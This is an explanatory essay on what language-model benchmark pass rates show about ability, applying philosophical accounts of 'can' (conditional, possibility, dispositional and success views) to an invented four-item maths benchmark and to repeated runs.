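# Whether Benchmark Pass Rates Measure Specific or General AI Capabilities

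## What a pass rate is, and two meanings of "general ability"

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a pass rate is the share of those tasks that a system solves. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, publish pass rates for new models, and public leaderboards rank models by them. Readers tend to turn these numbers into claims about ability, such as that a model with a high pass rate on contest problems "can do competition mathematics". Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that such claims are inferences. A score is evidence of a capability only given some theory of what it means to have that capability, and evaluators seldom state theirs.

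Philosophers developed their theories of ability for human beings, often for debates about free will, but some of their distinctions are useful without adopting any theory. One is between two senses of "general ability". In the first, an ability is general if a person keeps it even when she can't use it. In the second, it is general if it applies to a wide range of tasks. The same pass rate can be good evidence of general ability in one sense and poor evidence of it in the other.

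### How a pass rate is made

Suppose a researcher tests whether a language model can do competition mathematics, using a benchmark of four problems, called items, one each from algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting). The researcher decides in advance what counts as success on each item. Here, the model succeeds if its final answer matches a known whole number. When there is no answer key, as with written proofs, evaluators often have a second language model grade the answer against a rubric.

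The researcher then has to make several choices unrelated to mathematics. A language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token that might come next. To get an answer from it, the researcher needs a program that cuts text into tokens, a rule for drawing the next token from the scores, a "temperature" setting that controls how random the draw is, and a prompt that presents the problem. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count all of these as background conditions. They compare them to the conditions under which an imaginary expert, Kevin, has to tell Ming vases from forgeries: the lighting, how long he may look, and whether he may pick the vase up. Two researchers can give the same item to the same model and get different results because one of them included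 a few worked examples in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin admit that the line between model and conditions is largely a convention, and suggest treating whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test as part of the model.

A run is one attempt at one item. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments. It calls a run a trial and recommends several per item because results can vary between attempts. They can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from sampling, because of factors such as how the company serving the model batches its requests.

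Say the researcher gives the model five runs at each item:

| Item | Successful runs out of five | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5 | 1.0 |
| Number theory | 5 | 1.0 |
| Geometry | 2 | 0.4 |
| Combinatorics | 0 | 0.0 |

The pass rate is the average of the last column, (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.0) / 4 = 0.6, or 60%. The model's success rate was not 60% on any single item.

Averaging is also only one way to combine the runs. If the researcher counts an item as solved when at least one of its five runs succeeds (known as pass@k, here with k = 5), the pass rate for the same twenty runs is 75%. If a majority of an item's runs must succeed, the pass rate is 50%. The International Network advises evaluators to choose the rule that fits what they mean to measure, and to document it.

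Behind the plain average stands a model from the testing of human beings, which Jo and Wilson identify as classical test theory. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. For item i,

φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

where φᵢ is the observed result, θᵢ the model's true score on that item, and εᵢ an error that averages out to zero and does not depend on ability. Capability is then the average of the θᵢ, with every item counting as equally informative. Jo and Wilson find the assumption about errors somewhat reasonable for people and wrong for current AI systems, whose results shift systematically with features of the test. They propose, as a more realistic version,

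φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the wording of the item, r(h) is the shift due to settings such as temperature, and g(c) is the shift due to context, such as the instructions a company places before every conversation. The dots stand for any other shifts.

More runs reduce the effect of εᵢ but not that of s(xᵢ), because giving the model the geometry problem a thousand times in the same words produces the same shift each time. So the 60% describes only this model on these four items under these conditions, and any broader claim needs further argument.

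### The tennis player without a racquet

How much more needs arguing depends on what "can" means. The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that "he can" sometimes ascribes an ability, sometimes only a chance to do the thing, and sometimes both. Later writers have mostly contrasted having the ability with having both the ability and the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised April 2025) cites Tony Honoré's *Can and Can't* (1964) and Alfred Mele's *Agents' abilities* (2003) for this contrast, and explains it with two tennis players.

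The first player stands at the service line with a ball and a racquet. Every precondition for a serve is in place, so she has what the encyclopedia calls the specific ability to serve. The second has had the same training and has served many times, but she lacks the specific ability because she is miles from a court and has no racquet. There is still a good sense in which she can serve, and that is her general ability. Mele gives the example that he is able to golf, but not just now, because he is in his office and it is too small to hold a golf course. He still has the general ability, which distinguishes him from someone who never learned the game.

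Language models can also keep an ability while they are unable to use it. A model whose servers are down for maintenance cannot solve a geometry problem, but nobody concludes that it has lost the ability to do geometry. The same is true of a model given a problem too long for its input. Harding and Sharadin say they are concerned with standing capabilities like these, as in "Jian can hit a home run", rather than "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch".

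For the purpose of reading benchmark scores, it seems not to matter much whether a language model is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents: a glass has a disposition to break, but no ability to. Harding and Sharadin leave open whether any model is an agent and think the question matters little, because people already describe instruments and enzymes as able to do things (physicists hoped that a detector at the Large Hadron Collider would be "able to detect the Higgs boson"). The distinction between a standing power and an open opportunity also applies to a detector as well as to a tennis player.

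Philosophers disagree about which of the two kinds of ability is more basic. One proposal is that a specific ability is a general ability plus something further, such as an opportunity. Another, which the encyclopedia attributes to John Maier, is that having a general ability just is having specific abilities across a certain range of circumstances. The choice affects how to interpret benchmark results. If general abilities are more basic, a benchmark run is evidence of an underlying ability. If specific abilities are more basic, a series of runs is closer to a sample of the general ability itself, and the question becomes how well the sample covers the range of circumstances.

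### Breadth is a separate matter

In writing about AI, "general" usually refers to breadth. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes generality as performing well across a broad range of tasks, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it as operating across different contexts and tasks. *Defining AI Agents* also sets out two scales. Morris and colleagues (2023) sorted systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that breadth comes in degrees and proposed five levels, from a system that masters a single game but cannot transfer anything even to a closely related one, up to a system that can do every cognitive task people can.

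Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022) separates the two senses with an example of four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while music is playing. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal of any kind, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can do it to any music. When no music is playing, all four lack the opportunity, so whatever ability each has must be general in the tennis player's sense. But the four abilities still differ, since Margot's works with more kinds of music than Marvin's. This difference is one of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls an ability like Margot's more global and one like Marvin's more local.

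Kittle argues that "memorise a pack of cards" does not name a definite ability until one adds the set of circumstances in which success counts, which he calls the ability's definitional circumstances. An opportunity is then any actual situation in that set. Similarly, for AI, "solve competition problems" is incomplete until someone specifies the problems, their wording, the tools and the time allowed. A benchmark's items and background conditions supply one such set of circumstances, which may differ from the set a reader of the score has in mind.

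Two results about these sets matter for benchmarks. First, a local ability does not guarantee a more global one. Kittle's example is Dan, a nervous learner who can drive on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic, and perhaps nowhere else. If one of those conditions is dropped, he may fail in all the new situations this allows. Second, a global ability does not guarantee any particular local one. Kittle takes from Ann Whittle the example of Sally, a very good singer who freezes in front of her aunt. Similarly, a model that can solve nearly every kind of contest problem may fail on one kind, and the claim that it has the global ability can still be true.

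Philosophers have also confused the two senses. Kittle quotes Cyr and Swenson, who define someone as having a "general ability" if she would succeed in a wide range of circumstances. This makes breadth a requirement for the standing kind of ability and leaves no way to describe Marvin. The terms are easy to confuse because writers use them differently. Kittle uses "generic" for global and "specific" for local, whereas Harding and Sharadin use "generic" for abilities not tied to a time, as does *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems. From here on, "general" and "specific" have the meanings illustrated by the tennis player, "global" and "local" refer to the range of conditions in which an ability works, and "broad" and "narrow" describe how many kinds of task a capability covers.

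Kadri Vihvelin introduced another distinction, between narrow and wide abilities, which uses "narrow" in yet another sense. A narrow ability depends only on what its owner is like inside, so perfect duplicates share all their narrow abilities. A wide ability also depends on the surroundings. If only one of two copies of a language model has a calculator attached, the copies have the same narrow abilities but different wide ones, provided that the calculator does not count as part of the model.

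### Four meanings of one sentence

The distinction between general and specific is independent of the one between global and local, so all four combinations are possible. The table applies both distinctions to the sentence "the model can do competition mathematics". Its entries are illustrations and do not describe any actual model.

| | Global: works in a wide range of conditions | Local: works in a narrow range of conditions |
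|---|---|---|
| General: the model keeps it whether or not it can use it now | The model solves most contest problems in any branch of the subject, however worded, with or without a code tool. This is true even while its servers are down. | The model solves most short-answer algebra problems in English, in one prompt format, with a code tool. This too is true while its servers are down. |
| Specific: everything is in place on this occasion | The model is running, with a contest problem in its input and room to finish. It can solve the problem now, and could still do so if someone reworded it or took away the code tool. | The model is running, with an English algebra problem in its input, in the right format, and the code tool on. It can solve the problem now, but could not if someone reworded it or took away the tool. |

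Different facts would make the sentence false in different cells. A server failure would make both claims in the bottom row false but wouldn't affect those in the top row. If the model starts to fail when someone translates the problems into Portuguese, that is evidence against the claims in the left column but not those in the right, which never covered Portuguese. A company that plans to sell mathematics tutoring in Brazil needs the top left claim to be true, while a student with one algebra problem and the right software already open needs only the bottom right claim to be true.

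The researcher's twenty runs were done with everything in place, one wording per problem and one set of tools. In those respects they fall on the local side of the table, even though the four problems come from four branches of mathematics. Inferring a standing ability from these runs requires assuming that other occasions of the same sort would go much as these did. Inferring a global ability also requires assuming that other conditions would not matter much, and the example of Dan the driver shows that success in the original conditions cannot establish this. According to *Just aware enough*, José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the measurement of intelligence, argued in 2017 that specialised systems are best judged task by task, while more general ones need their abilities evaluated. Language models are general-purpose systems, so much of the interest in their scores lies in the inference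 to a global ability.

That leaves three questions about any pass rate. Does it show that the model can solve each tested problem on a given occasion, even though eight of the twenty runs in the invented case failed? Does it show a standing ability, which the model keeps between tests even if it sometimes fails? Or does it show a broad capability, which extends to problems and kinds of task outside the benchmark?

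## What one success or one failure shows about an ability

In *Ifs and Cans* (1956), J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. As Schwarz retells the case in *Ability and possibility* (2020), the golfer knows that he had the ability to hole it in the exact circumstances he was in. If he is right, his ability is fallible, which means that he can have it and still sometimes fail when he tries to use it.

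Suppose a researcher runs a language model ten times on one contest problem, with the same prompt and settings, and the model solves it once. Whether the model can solve the problem depends on what "can" means, and on some accounts the answer differs from one run to the next. If a model can have an ability and still sometimes fail, the nine failures don't rule out that it has the ability, but the one success could have been luck.

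### If she tried, she would succeed

Austin's golfer makes trouble for one of the oldest accounts of ability, the conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

On one view, a person has an ability if they would succeed when they tried. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a version of this idea appears in David Hume, and in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) trace its modern form to G. E. Moore's work of 1912. The idea fits most everyday cases. Most people would raise an arm if they tried but would not lift a car, and they say they can do the first but not the second.

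The putt is a problem for the conditional analysis because of how philosophers usually evaluate a sentence such as "he would succeed if he tried". They consider the possible situation in which he tries that is otherwise most like the actual one. When the golfer tries and misses, that situation is the actual one, since no situation is more like the actual one than itself. So it is false that he would have holed the putt if he had tried, and the conditional analysis implies that he couldn't have holed it. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, also point out that people can sensibly say, before a shot, that a golfer is able to make it but might miss. If the conditional analysis were right, that would be as incoherent as saying that he will make it if he tries, but might not.

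The same rule applies to successes. If someone tries and succeeds, the most similar situation in which she tries is again the actual one, where she succeeds. Every attempt therefore settles whether she could do it on that occasion. If each run counts as a try, the model could solve the problem on the run that succeeded but not on the other nine.

Some defenders accept this result. They take the analysis to cover only specific ability, so the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but kept his general ability to hole putts like it. Vetter and Jaster think this reply has unwelcome consequences. If someone tries to pick up a coin and it slips, a defender has to say that she lacked even the specific ability to pick it up. A defender also has to say that Austin's golfer is wrong about his putt. The reply also leaves general ability unexplained. A gymnast who is drunk or on a shaky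 boat keeps her general ability to do a handstand, although she would fall over if she tried. If the conditional analysis covers only specific ability, it settles what the model could do on each of the ten runs but leaves its general ability open.

### Agents who are unable to try

Someone can also meet the condition without having the ability, the reverse of the putt case. Keith Lehrer imagined a man facing a bowl of small red candies that remind him of drops of blood. His aversion is so strong that he can't touch one. Yet if he chose to take a candy, he would succeed, because he would only make that choice if the aversion had gone. Roderick Chisholm raised a similar objection in 1964. Vetter and Jaster discuss another example, from Peter van Inwagen, in which Betty is in a coma and so can't raise her arm. If she tried, she would be awake, and her arm would go up. In each case, whatever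 prevents the person from acting also prevents them from trying, so supposing that they try removes the obstacle.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan are not entirely convinced that the man with the phobia would succeed if he tried. They put more weight on a less dramatic case, in which Ann invites John to dinner and he replies that he isn't able to come because he is going to a movie. His reply can be true in ordinary conversation, even though he would get to dinner if he tried. They also mention David, who is healthy and can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but who would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally if he tried to do so.

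The phobia and coma cases don't bear directly on a model that has made ten attempts. They would matter for a model that declines to attempt the problem, because we would then have to decide what would count as trying.

### Another way of doing it

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan keep the idea that ability depends on what would happen if someone tried, but they allow her to try something else. They call the result the act conditional analysis:

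S can do A if and only if, for some available action B, S would do A if S tried to do B.

A person may be able to do something by trying to do it or by trying to do something else. David can breathe normally because he could try to work on a paper, and he would then breathe normally. If the golfer aimed left of a certain tree and missed because of a freak gust, he was still able to make the shot if aiming right of the tree would have worked. The man with the phobia is unable to take a candy because he couldn't reasonably decide to take one, so that action isn't available to him.

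The account now depends on which actions are available. Suppose Lizzie can press only one of a hundred buttons, and she doesn't know that the seventh is the only one that wins a prize. If pressing the seventh button counts as available, Lizzie can win, because she could try something that would win. Most people would hesitate to say that she can. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore propose that an action is normally available only if the agent knows that it would bring about the result in question (or would prevent it). Given what Lizzie actually knows, it isn't clearly true that she can win. But people can also speak objectively, taking all the relevant facts as known. A bystander who knows the wiring might say that she can win and only has to press the seventh button.

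The golfer example needs this objective reading because the golfer didn't know about the gust. The reading doesn't imply that every golfer can hole every putt. A poor golfer who knew about the wind would probably still miss, because he couldn't reliably hit the ball where he aimed it.

Failures can have causes other than ignorance. Mandelkern and colleagues describe several ways the basketball player Stephen Curry might miss a difficult three-point shot. If he didn't know that a teammate was about to block a defender for him, he was able to make the shot on the objective reading. If he was too tired to move correctly, he wasn't able to make it that time. If he lost focus, he may have been able to make it, because there was a precise movement that would have worked and he never really tried it. They also allow a generic reading, on which "Curry can make this shot" means that he can make shots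 of this kind in a suitable proportion of normal situations. They suggest that half the time may be enough for a risky shot.

The model's nine failures might differ in the same way. On one run, it may have started with a method that doesn't work when it could have used another and carried it out correctly. That resembles the golfer who aimed left of the tree, and it would be correct to say the model could have solved the problem on that run. On another run, it may have chosen the right method and made an arithmetic error, which looks more like Curry's tired legs. An evaluator might be able to distinguish these cases by reading the failed attempts, but not from a count of one success in ten. On the generic reading, whether one in ten is a suitable proportion depends on how often comparable solvers succeed.

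The objective reading is hard to apply to models, however. On that reading, Lizzie can win because pressing a button takes no skill, but the poor golfer still can't make his shot because hitting a golf ball does. For a language model, printing a particular number is like pressing a button. If the answer is 204, the model would solve the problem by printing "204", which it can do, so on this reading even a model that never gets the answer can solve the problem. Using the repaired analysis for benchmarks therefore requires excluding such actions. The natural way to exclude them is to require that the model could work out that 204 is the answer, but that is close to the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar complaint about the human cases, that Mandelkern and colleagues never explain, without relying on some notion of ability, why taking a candy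 is available to most people and not to Lehrer's man. Mandelkern and colleagues accept the circularity because they aim to clarify ability claims, not to reduce them to something else.

### Success in some possible case

The possibility account, which David Lewis proposed in 1976 and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed from 1977 on, takes "S can do A" to mean that S does A in at least one relevant possible case, with no reference to trying. The relevant cases share certain facts with the actual one, and the conversation determines which facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a thief has stolen Jane's bike. If we hold fixed only facts about her body, she rides the bike in some cases, so she can ride it. If we also hold the theft fixed, she rides it in none, so she can't. The account therefore covers both general and specific ability.

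It also easily explains Austin's putt, because the ball drops in some possible case with the same golfer and the same green. A failure by itself is therefore no evidence against an ability, but a single success proves it, since what actually happens is always one of the relevant possible cases.

By this standard, the model's one success is enough to show that it can solve the problem, and even that success may not be needed. Unless the sampling rule discards low-scoring tokens, every token has some chance of coming next. For any problem whose answer fits in the model's output, there is therefore a possible run in which the model prints the right answer, so it can solve the problem even if it fails on all ten runs. Holding the random draws fixed as well avoids this result, but then the model could only have done what it did on each run, so it could solve the problem on one run and not on the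 other nine. Whether the ten runs show that the model can always solve the problem or could solve it only once depends on which facts are held fixed.

Mandelkern and colleagues think that the possibility account attributes abilities too easily. In their example, Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits a dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. Hitting it is consistent with everything about her body and surroundings, so her claim is plainly true on this account, but most people would not accept it. Counting only normal cases doesn't help much, because a rule that excluded the bullseye would also exclude things Susie can do. She speaks English, so she can certainly say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening line of a famous work of philosophy, but it would be at least as abnormal for a small child to say that as to hit a bullseye.

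Lewis later proposed another account, in an outline dated January 2001, on which someone is able to do a thing if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it. An obstacle is something that would cause her not to do it and that would still be there if things were slightly different. The freak gust is not an obstacle, because a slight change in the weather would remove it, so the golfer was able to make his shot. An unlucky token on one of the model's failed runs is like the gust. A tokeniser that garbled the problem's numbers in the same way every time would be more like an obstacle, but the one success is evidence that nothing of this kind made success impossible. It is harder to say what follows about Susie, because her poor aim would survive a slight change in the circumstances, but a slightly different throw would have hit the bullseye.

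### Lucky throws and blind draws

Anthony Kenny, writing in the 1970s, argued that no version of the possibility account could be right. If ability is a kind of possibility, he reasoned, it should obey the usual logical principles for possibility, and it breaks two of them:

(1) A → ◇A

(2) ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)

The diamond means "it is possible that", which on the possibility account becomes "S can" here. Principle (1) then means that anyone who does something can do it. Principle (2) means that anyone who can do one thing or another can do the first or can do the second.

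Against (1), Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't do it again. Kenny thinks the player hit it without having the ability to. Against (2), Kenny points out that he can pick from a pack a card that is either red or black, since any card will do. But if he can't see the faces, he can't pick a red card on request, or a black one.

The second case creates a harder problem for the possibility account. Suppose Kenny can pick a card that is red or black. On the account, there is a relevant possible case in which he picks such a card, and that card is either red or black. If it is red, he can pick a red card, because there is a relevant case in which he does. If it is black, he can pick a black card by the same reasoning. The account therefore implies that he can do at least one of these, but Kenny denies that he can do either.

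Defenders can give up principle (1) and keep most of the theory, because some well-known logics of possibility do without it. They can't do the same with (2), which holds even in the weakest standard system. Mark Brown changed the account so that "S can do A" means that there is some set of cases in *all* of which S does A. Principle (2) then no longer holds, because there can be a set of cases in which every card is red or black but no set in which every card is red. On this view, an ability has to bring about its result across a range of cases, not just in a single lucky one.

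Mandelkern and colleagues answer Kenny differently. They think that on a particular draw, either he can pick a red card or he can pick a black one, but there may be no fact about which. They agree that (2) fails for claims about what he can generally do, because it may be true in most situations that he can pick a red or a black card, but not true in most situations that he can pick a red one.

Kenny's other example is closer to a benchmark. He never knows whether "seize" follows the "i before e" rule, so he guesses, and he spells it correctly half the time. He counts each correct spelling as a success without an ability. Multiple-choice items allow the same kind of success. A model that picks at random among ten options in each of ten runs has about a 65% chance of being right at least once, so one success in ten would be no reason to say that it can solve the problem. If the answer is a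 whole number from 0 to 999, that chance falls to about 1%, so random picking is a poor explanation for a success. Even then, the model might have narrowed the answer to a few likely numbers and guessed among those.

### Rolling a six

One response to Kenny is that "ability" has two senses. Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability, which a person shows just by doing something, from intentional ability, which requires control over the result. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll one but not the intentional ability, because nothing she did made a six more likely than any other number. The hopeless darts player is in much the same position when he hits the bullseye. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that control may come in degrees, so there may be no sharp line between simple and intentional ability.

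In the simple sense, the model was able to solve the problem on the run that succeeded. Whether it had an intentional ability depends on how it succeeded. Each token was drawn at random, but the possible tokens were not equally likely. If the model's calculations made the right answer much more likely than it would otherwise have been, the model had some control over the result, even if nine runs in ten still failed.

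Schwarz makes a similar, though not identical, distinction between two readings of "can". He agrees with Kenny and others that accidental success is sometimes not enough for ability, but he wants to keep the possibility account. His main example is Maisy, who is standing in front of a locked safe and doesn't know the combination, 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, and doing so would open the safe. She can therefore open the safe on the reading Schwarz calls effective, but not on the one he calls transparent, because she wouldn't know which number to dial.

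Schwarz sees no natural way to get the second reading just by choosing the relevant cases differently, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. Maisy opens the safe in every case in which she dials 448-961-5237, so excluding all the cases in which she opens it would imply that she can't dial the number either, and she plainly can. Schwarz proposes instead to restrict what counts as opening the safe. Maisy has the transparent ability only if, in some relevant case, she opens the safe because of a decision that itself gives her good reason to expect success, at least on the assumption that opening it is in her power. That assumption covers people who underestimate themselves. Dotty, for example, wrongly thinks that the only door of her room is locked, but she can still open it because she knows what she would have to do if it were possible.

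This account also yields an objection to the conditional analysis. Suppose that if Maisy tried to open the safe, she would, by luck, dial the right combination on her first attempt. Then she would succeed if she tried, but it still isn't true without qualification that she can open the safe.

The weaker reading isn't always trivial. When people say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they mean that he can run a race that turns out to take that time, which almost nobody else can do. They don't mean that he can finish in exactly 9.58 seconds at will. Claims about a model's best result in many attempts are often like this, and in that sense a model that finds a correct answer once in ten runs may have done something impressive.

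The model can solve its problem in the effective sense. The transparent sense is harder to apply because it isn't clear that a model makes decisions. If starting an attempt counts as a decision, a success rate of one in ten gives little reason to expect the attempt to succeed. But Schwarz doesn't require a high success rate. He imagines Betsy, a novice darts player, who learns from a time traveller that her next throw will hit the bullseye. He thinks she can then hit it even in the transparent sense, although her aim is no better than before.

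### The chance of being able

Schwarz's 2021 blog post *Ability, control, and chance* names two intuitions that lead people to reject his view. The first is that an ability has to work reliably in a variety of circumstances. The second is that it requires control, so that a person can guarantee the result without relying on luck. Mandelkern (2024) argues against the second in *Chance, Ability, and Control*. In an earlier paper with Schultheis and Boylan, he had described ability claims as a kind of guarantee, and he now lists that paper among those that tie ability to control.

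Mandelkern's evidence comes from asking how likely it is that someone can do something. If Susie, the child with the darts, hits one bullseye in a thousand throws and will throw at 3 pm, he puts the chance that she will be able to hit a bullseye then at 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance should be zero, since everyone is certain that Susie has no real control over where the dart lands. He says the same about a version of Kenny's cards. When Alice draws a card at random, there is a 50% chance that she can draw a red one. It would be wrong to *assert* that she can, but only because it is too uncertain.

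One might suspect that people who answer 0.1% are really giving the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye. Mandelkern separates the two with a basketball player, Ginger, who makes 10% of her free throws. Her coach has a 20% chance of sending her on to take one. The chance that Ginger will make a free throw is then 2%. But if the coach asks an assistant for the chance that she *can* make one, the natural answer is still 10%. In cases like these,

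Pr(S can do A) = Pr(S does A, given that S tries)

Mandelkern thinks this pattern supports some form of conditional analysis. The possibility account would make it almost certain that Susie can hit the bullseye, since hitting it is certainly possible. The pattern also fits the claim that anyone who tries and succeeds was able to succeed. If one claim follows from another, it must be at least as probable as the other, and in his examples being able to do something is always at least as probable as trying and succeeding.

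The evidence is fairly thin: Mandelkern's own judgements, some informal polling and input from a few speakers of Hindi and French. He also admits that the equation has exceptions, such as David's breathing, and that the probabilities are a problem for the act conditional analysis he helped to develop. Ann has two shuffled packs and may draw one card from either. If drawing from the first and drawing from the second count as separate available actions, the chance that at least one of them would produce a club is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. But most people would put the chance that Ann can draw a club at 1/4 (or at 1, if they think of her as free to take any card she likes). 7/16 corresponds to pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, but Ann has only one attempt.

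The model is in Ginger's position. On the run that succeeded, it was able to solve the problem, whether or not it had control. If its true success rate is one in ten, there is a 10% chance that it will be able to solve the problem on the next run. The 10% is the probability that it will have the ability on that run, not a measure of how much ability it has. The true rate is also uncertain after so few runs, since one success in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 44%.

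The discussion so far concerns specific ability. Mandelkern thinks Kenny's darts example mixes up two questions: whether hitting a bullseye shows that a player could hit that one, and whether it shows that he can hit bullseyes in general. He answers yes to the first and expects nobody to answer yes to the second. A claim about the model's general ability likewise requires some view about how often the model has to succeed, and in which circumstances.

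## Accounts of ability as success in enough cases

Tony Honoré thought in 1964 that the test for "can" depends on how the word is used. When it refers to one particular action, someone who tried and succeeded could do it, and someone who tried and failed could not. When it refers to a standing ability, a single attempt isn't enough to tell. A typist who says that she can type means that she normally succeeds when she tries. The philosopher Romy Jaster quotes both tests in her book *Agents' abilities* (2020).

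The first test gives the same answer as the conditional analysis for the model that solved a contest problem once in ten runs. The claim "it can solve this problem" looks false under the second test, because the model normally fails.

But "normally" can mean "most of the time" or "when conditions are normal", and an agent can succeed normally in one sense but not the other. A typist with a broken keyboard fails every time but still knows how to type. Some philosophers explain failures mainly by abnormal conditions, whereas Jaster counts how often the agent succeeds.

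### Abilities that something masks

A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging won't break if someone strikes it. It is still fragile, and philosophers say that the packaging masks its fragility. In the 2000s Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara argued that abilities are dispositions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Fara's version, which amounts to this:

An agent S has the ability to do an action A in circumstances C if and only if S is disposed to do A when S tries to do it in C.

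The gymnast on the shaky boat then poses no problem, because the boat only masks her disposition, as packaging masks the fragility of glass. Similarly, if a faulty server cut off every answer after ten words, a model could fail every contest problem and still have the ability to solve them.

Randolph Clarke objected that this is not a theory of ability. If something would stop a person from acting, and she has no control over whether it is there, then in an ordinary sense she can't act, whatever her dispositions. The encyclopedia suggests the reply that dispositionalists are describing general ability and that Clarke's person lacks only the specific ability.

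Betty, the coma patient who can't raise her arm, is a harder case, because she still seems disposed to raise it if she tries. Fara answers that nothing has a disposition to respond to a condition it can't be in, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Clarke points out that salt would then stop being soluble when sealed in an unbreakable container. Vihvelin suggests that an ability can be a bundle of dispositions, including those involved in choosing for reasons, and that Betty lacks some of them. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma might leave the mechanisms behind these dispositions intact and only deprive them of input. Betty would then have all the dispositions needed to add 279 and 315 in her head, but there would still be a good sense in which she couldn't do it.

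Vetter and Jaster also think a disposition must show itself fairly reliably, while some abilities need not. Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in record time, but he almost always fails when he tries. Kenny thought one success might be enough for some feats, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow across Niagara Falls on a tightrope.

Masking does little to explain the model's nine failures either. The prompt and settings were the same on all ten runs, so nothing interfered with the nine failed runs that was absent from the successful one, unless the random draws themselves count as interference. Masking explains why an able agent fails in bad conditions, but not why it fails in good ones, or how often that may happen before we should say that the agent lacks the ability.

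### Competence and the baseball hitter

Ernest Sosa and John Greco developed similar accounts as part of a theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something when she has a true belief because she exercised a cognitive ability. For Sosa, a competence is a disposition, based in the agent, that would make success certain or highly likely in suitably normal conditions. Greco defines ability relative to an environment. An agent has an ability in an environment if she succeeds at a high rate across the close possible worlds where she is in that environment and in the right conditions.

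Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, uses Greco's example of hitting fastballs in baseball. It doesn't count against a hitter that he would miss in the dark or with sand in his eyes, because these conditions are abnormal for the task.

The same hitter also fails in good light. Even the best professionals fail to get a hit in well over half their turns at bat, but nobody concludes that they can't hit. If "highly likely" means more likely than not, Sosa's definition excludes them. A defender could reply that what counts as a high rate depends on the task, and that 30% is high when most people would almost never get a hit against the same pitcher. By the same reasoning, a model that solves 30% of a set of very hard problems might count as having the ability to solve them. But applying the definition this way requires deciding what rate is high for each task, as well as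 specifying normal conditions.

A success rate also depends on which cases are counted. Vetter and Jaster consider the idea that an ability is a disposition to do something successfully whenever one does it at all. Usain Bolt would then be able to run 100 metres in under five seconds, because if he ever did so, he would have succeeded. To avoid this result, we have to count successes among attempts.

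### Jaster's success view

Jaster does count successes among attempts, or more exactly among intentions. In its simple form, her success view is:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A.

If I is the size of the set of relevant situations in which S intends to do A, and P is the size of the part of that set in which S does it, the share is

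v = P / I

Jaster calls v the modal success rate ("modal" because it concerns what is possible). A darts player can hit the bullseye if v for hitting it is high enough. Austin's golfer can miss this putt and still have the ability, because his miss is one case among many. Susie hits one bullseye in a thousand throws, so her rate is about 0.001. That is too low for most purposes, so the view explains why people reject her claim that she can hit one.

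On this view, ability depends on what happens when the agent sets out to act, as in the conditional analysis, but the most similar case has no special weight. The other relevant cases count too, as they do in the possibility account, though one success among them is rarely enough.

Jaster chose intentions over desires because people often don't act on their desires. Someone who wants to go dancing but would rather sleep will stay in, and that is no evidence that she can't dance. Jaster also rejected trying, because many philosophers regard it as an action. If it is, she would also have to explain the ability to try, and she could only say that a person can try if she tries often enough when she tries to try.

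Her appeal to intentions also deals with the case of Betty. If we count only situations in which Betty is in a coma, Betty never forms the intention, so I is zero and the fraction is undefined. Without a large enough share of successes, Betty lacks the ability. The view therefore requires that the agent intends to do the thing in at least one relevant case.

As on the possibility account, general and specific abilities differ in which facts we hold fixed. Fred used to do handstands easily but now has a broken arm. If we hold fixed his muscles and sense of balance but let the state of his arm vary, he succeeds in most cases, so he has the general ability. If we also hold the broken arm fixed, he fails in most cases, so he lacks the specific ability. If we hold everything fixed, only the actual situation is left, and his success rate is either one or zero, provided he intends to do a handstand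 at all. This is Honoré's test for particular actions.

Other philosophers had proposed that general abilities depend only on what the agent is like inside. Jaster disagrees, because the ability to baptise depends on social practices and the ability to impress John depends heavily on what John is like. For a general ability, we hold fixed whatever stays stable as the agent moves from one situation to another.

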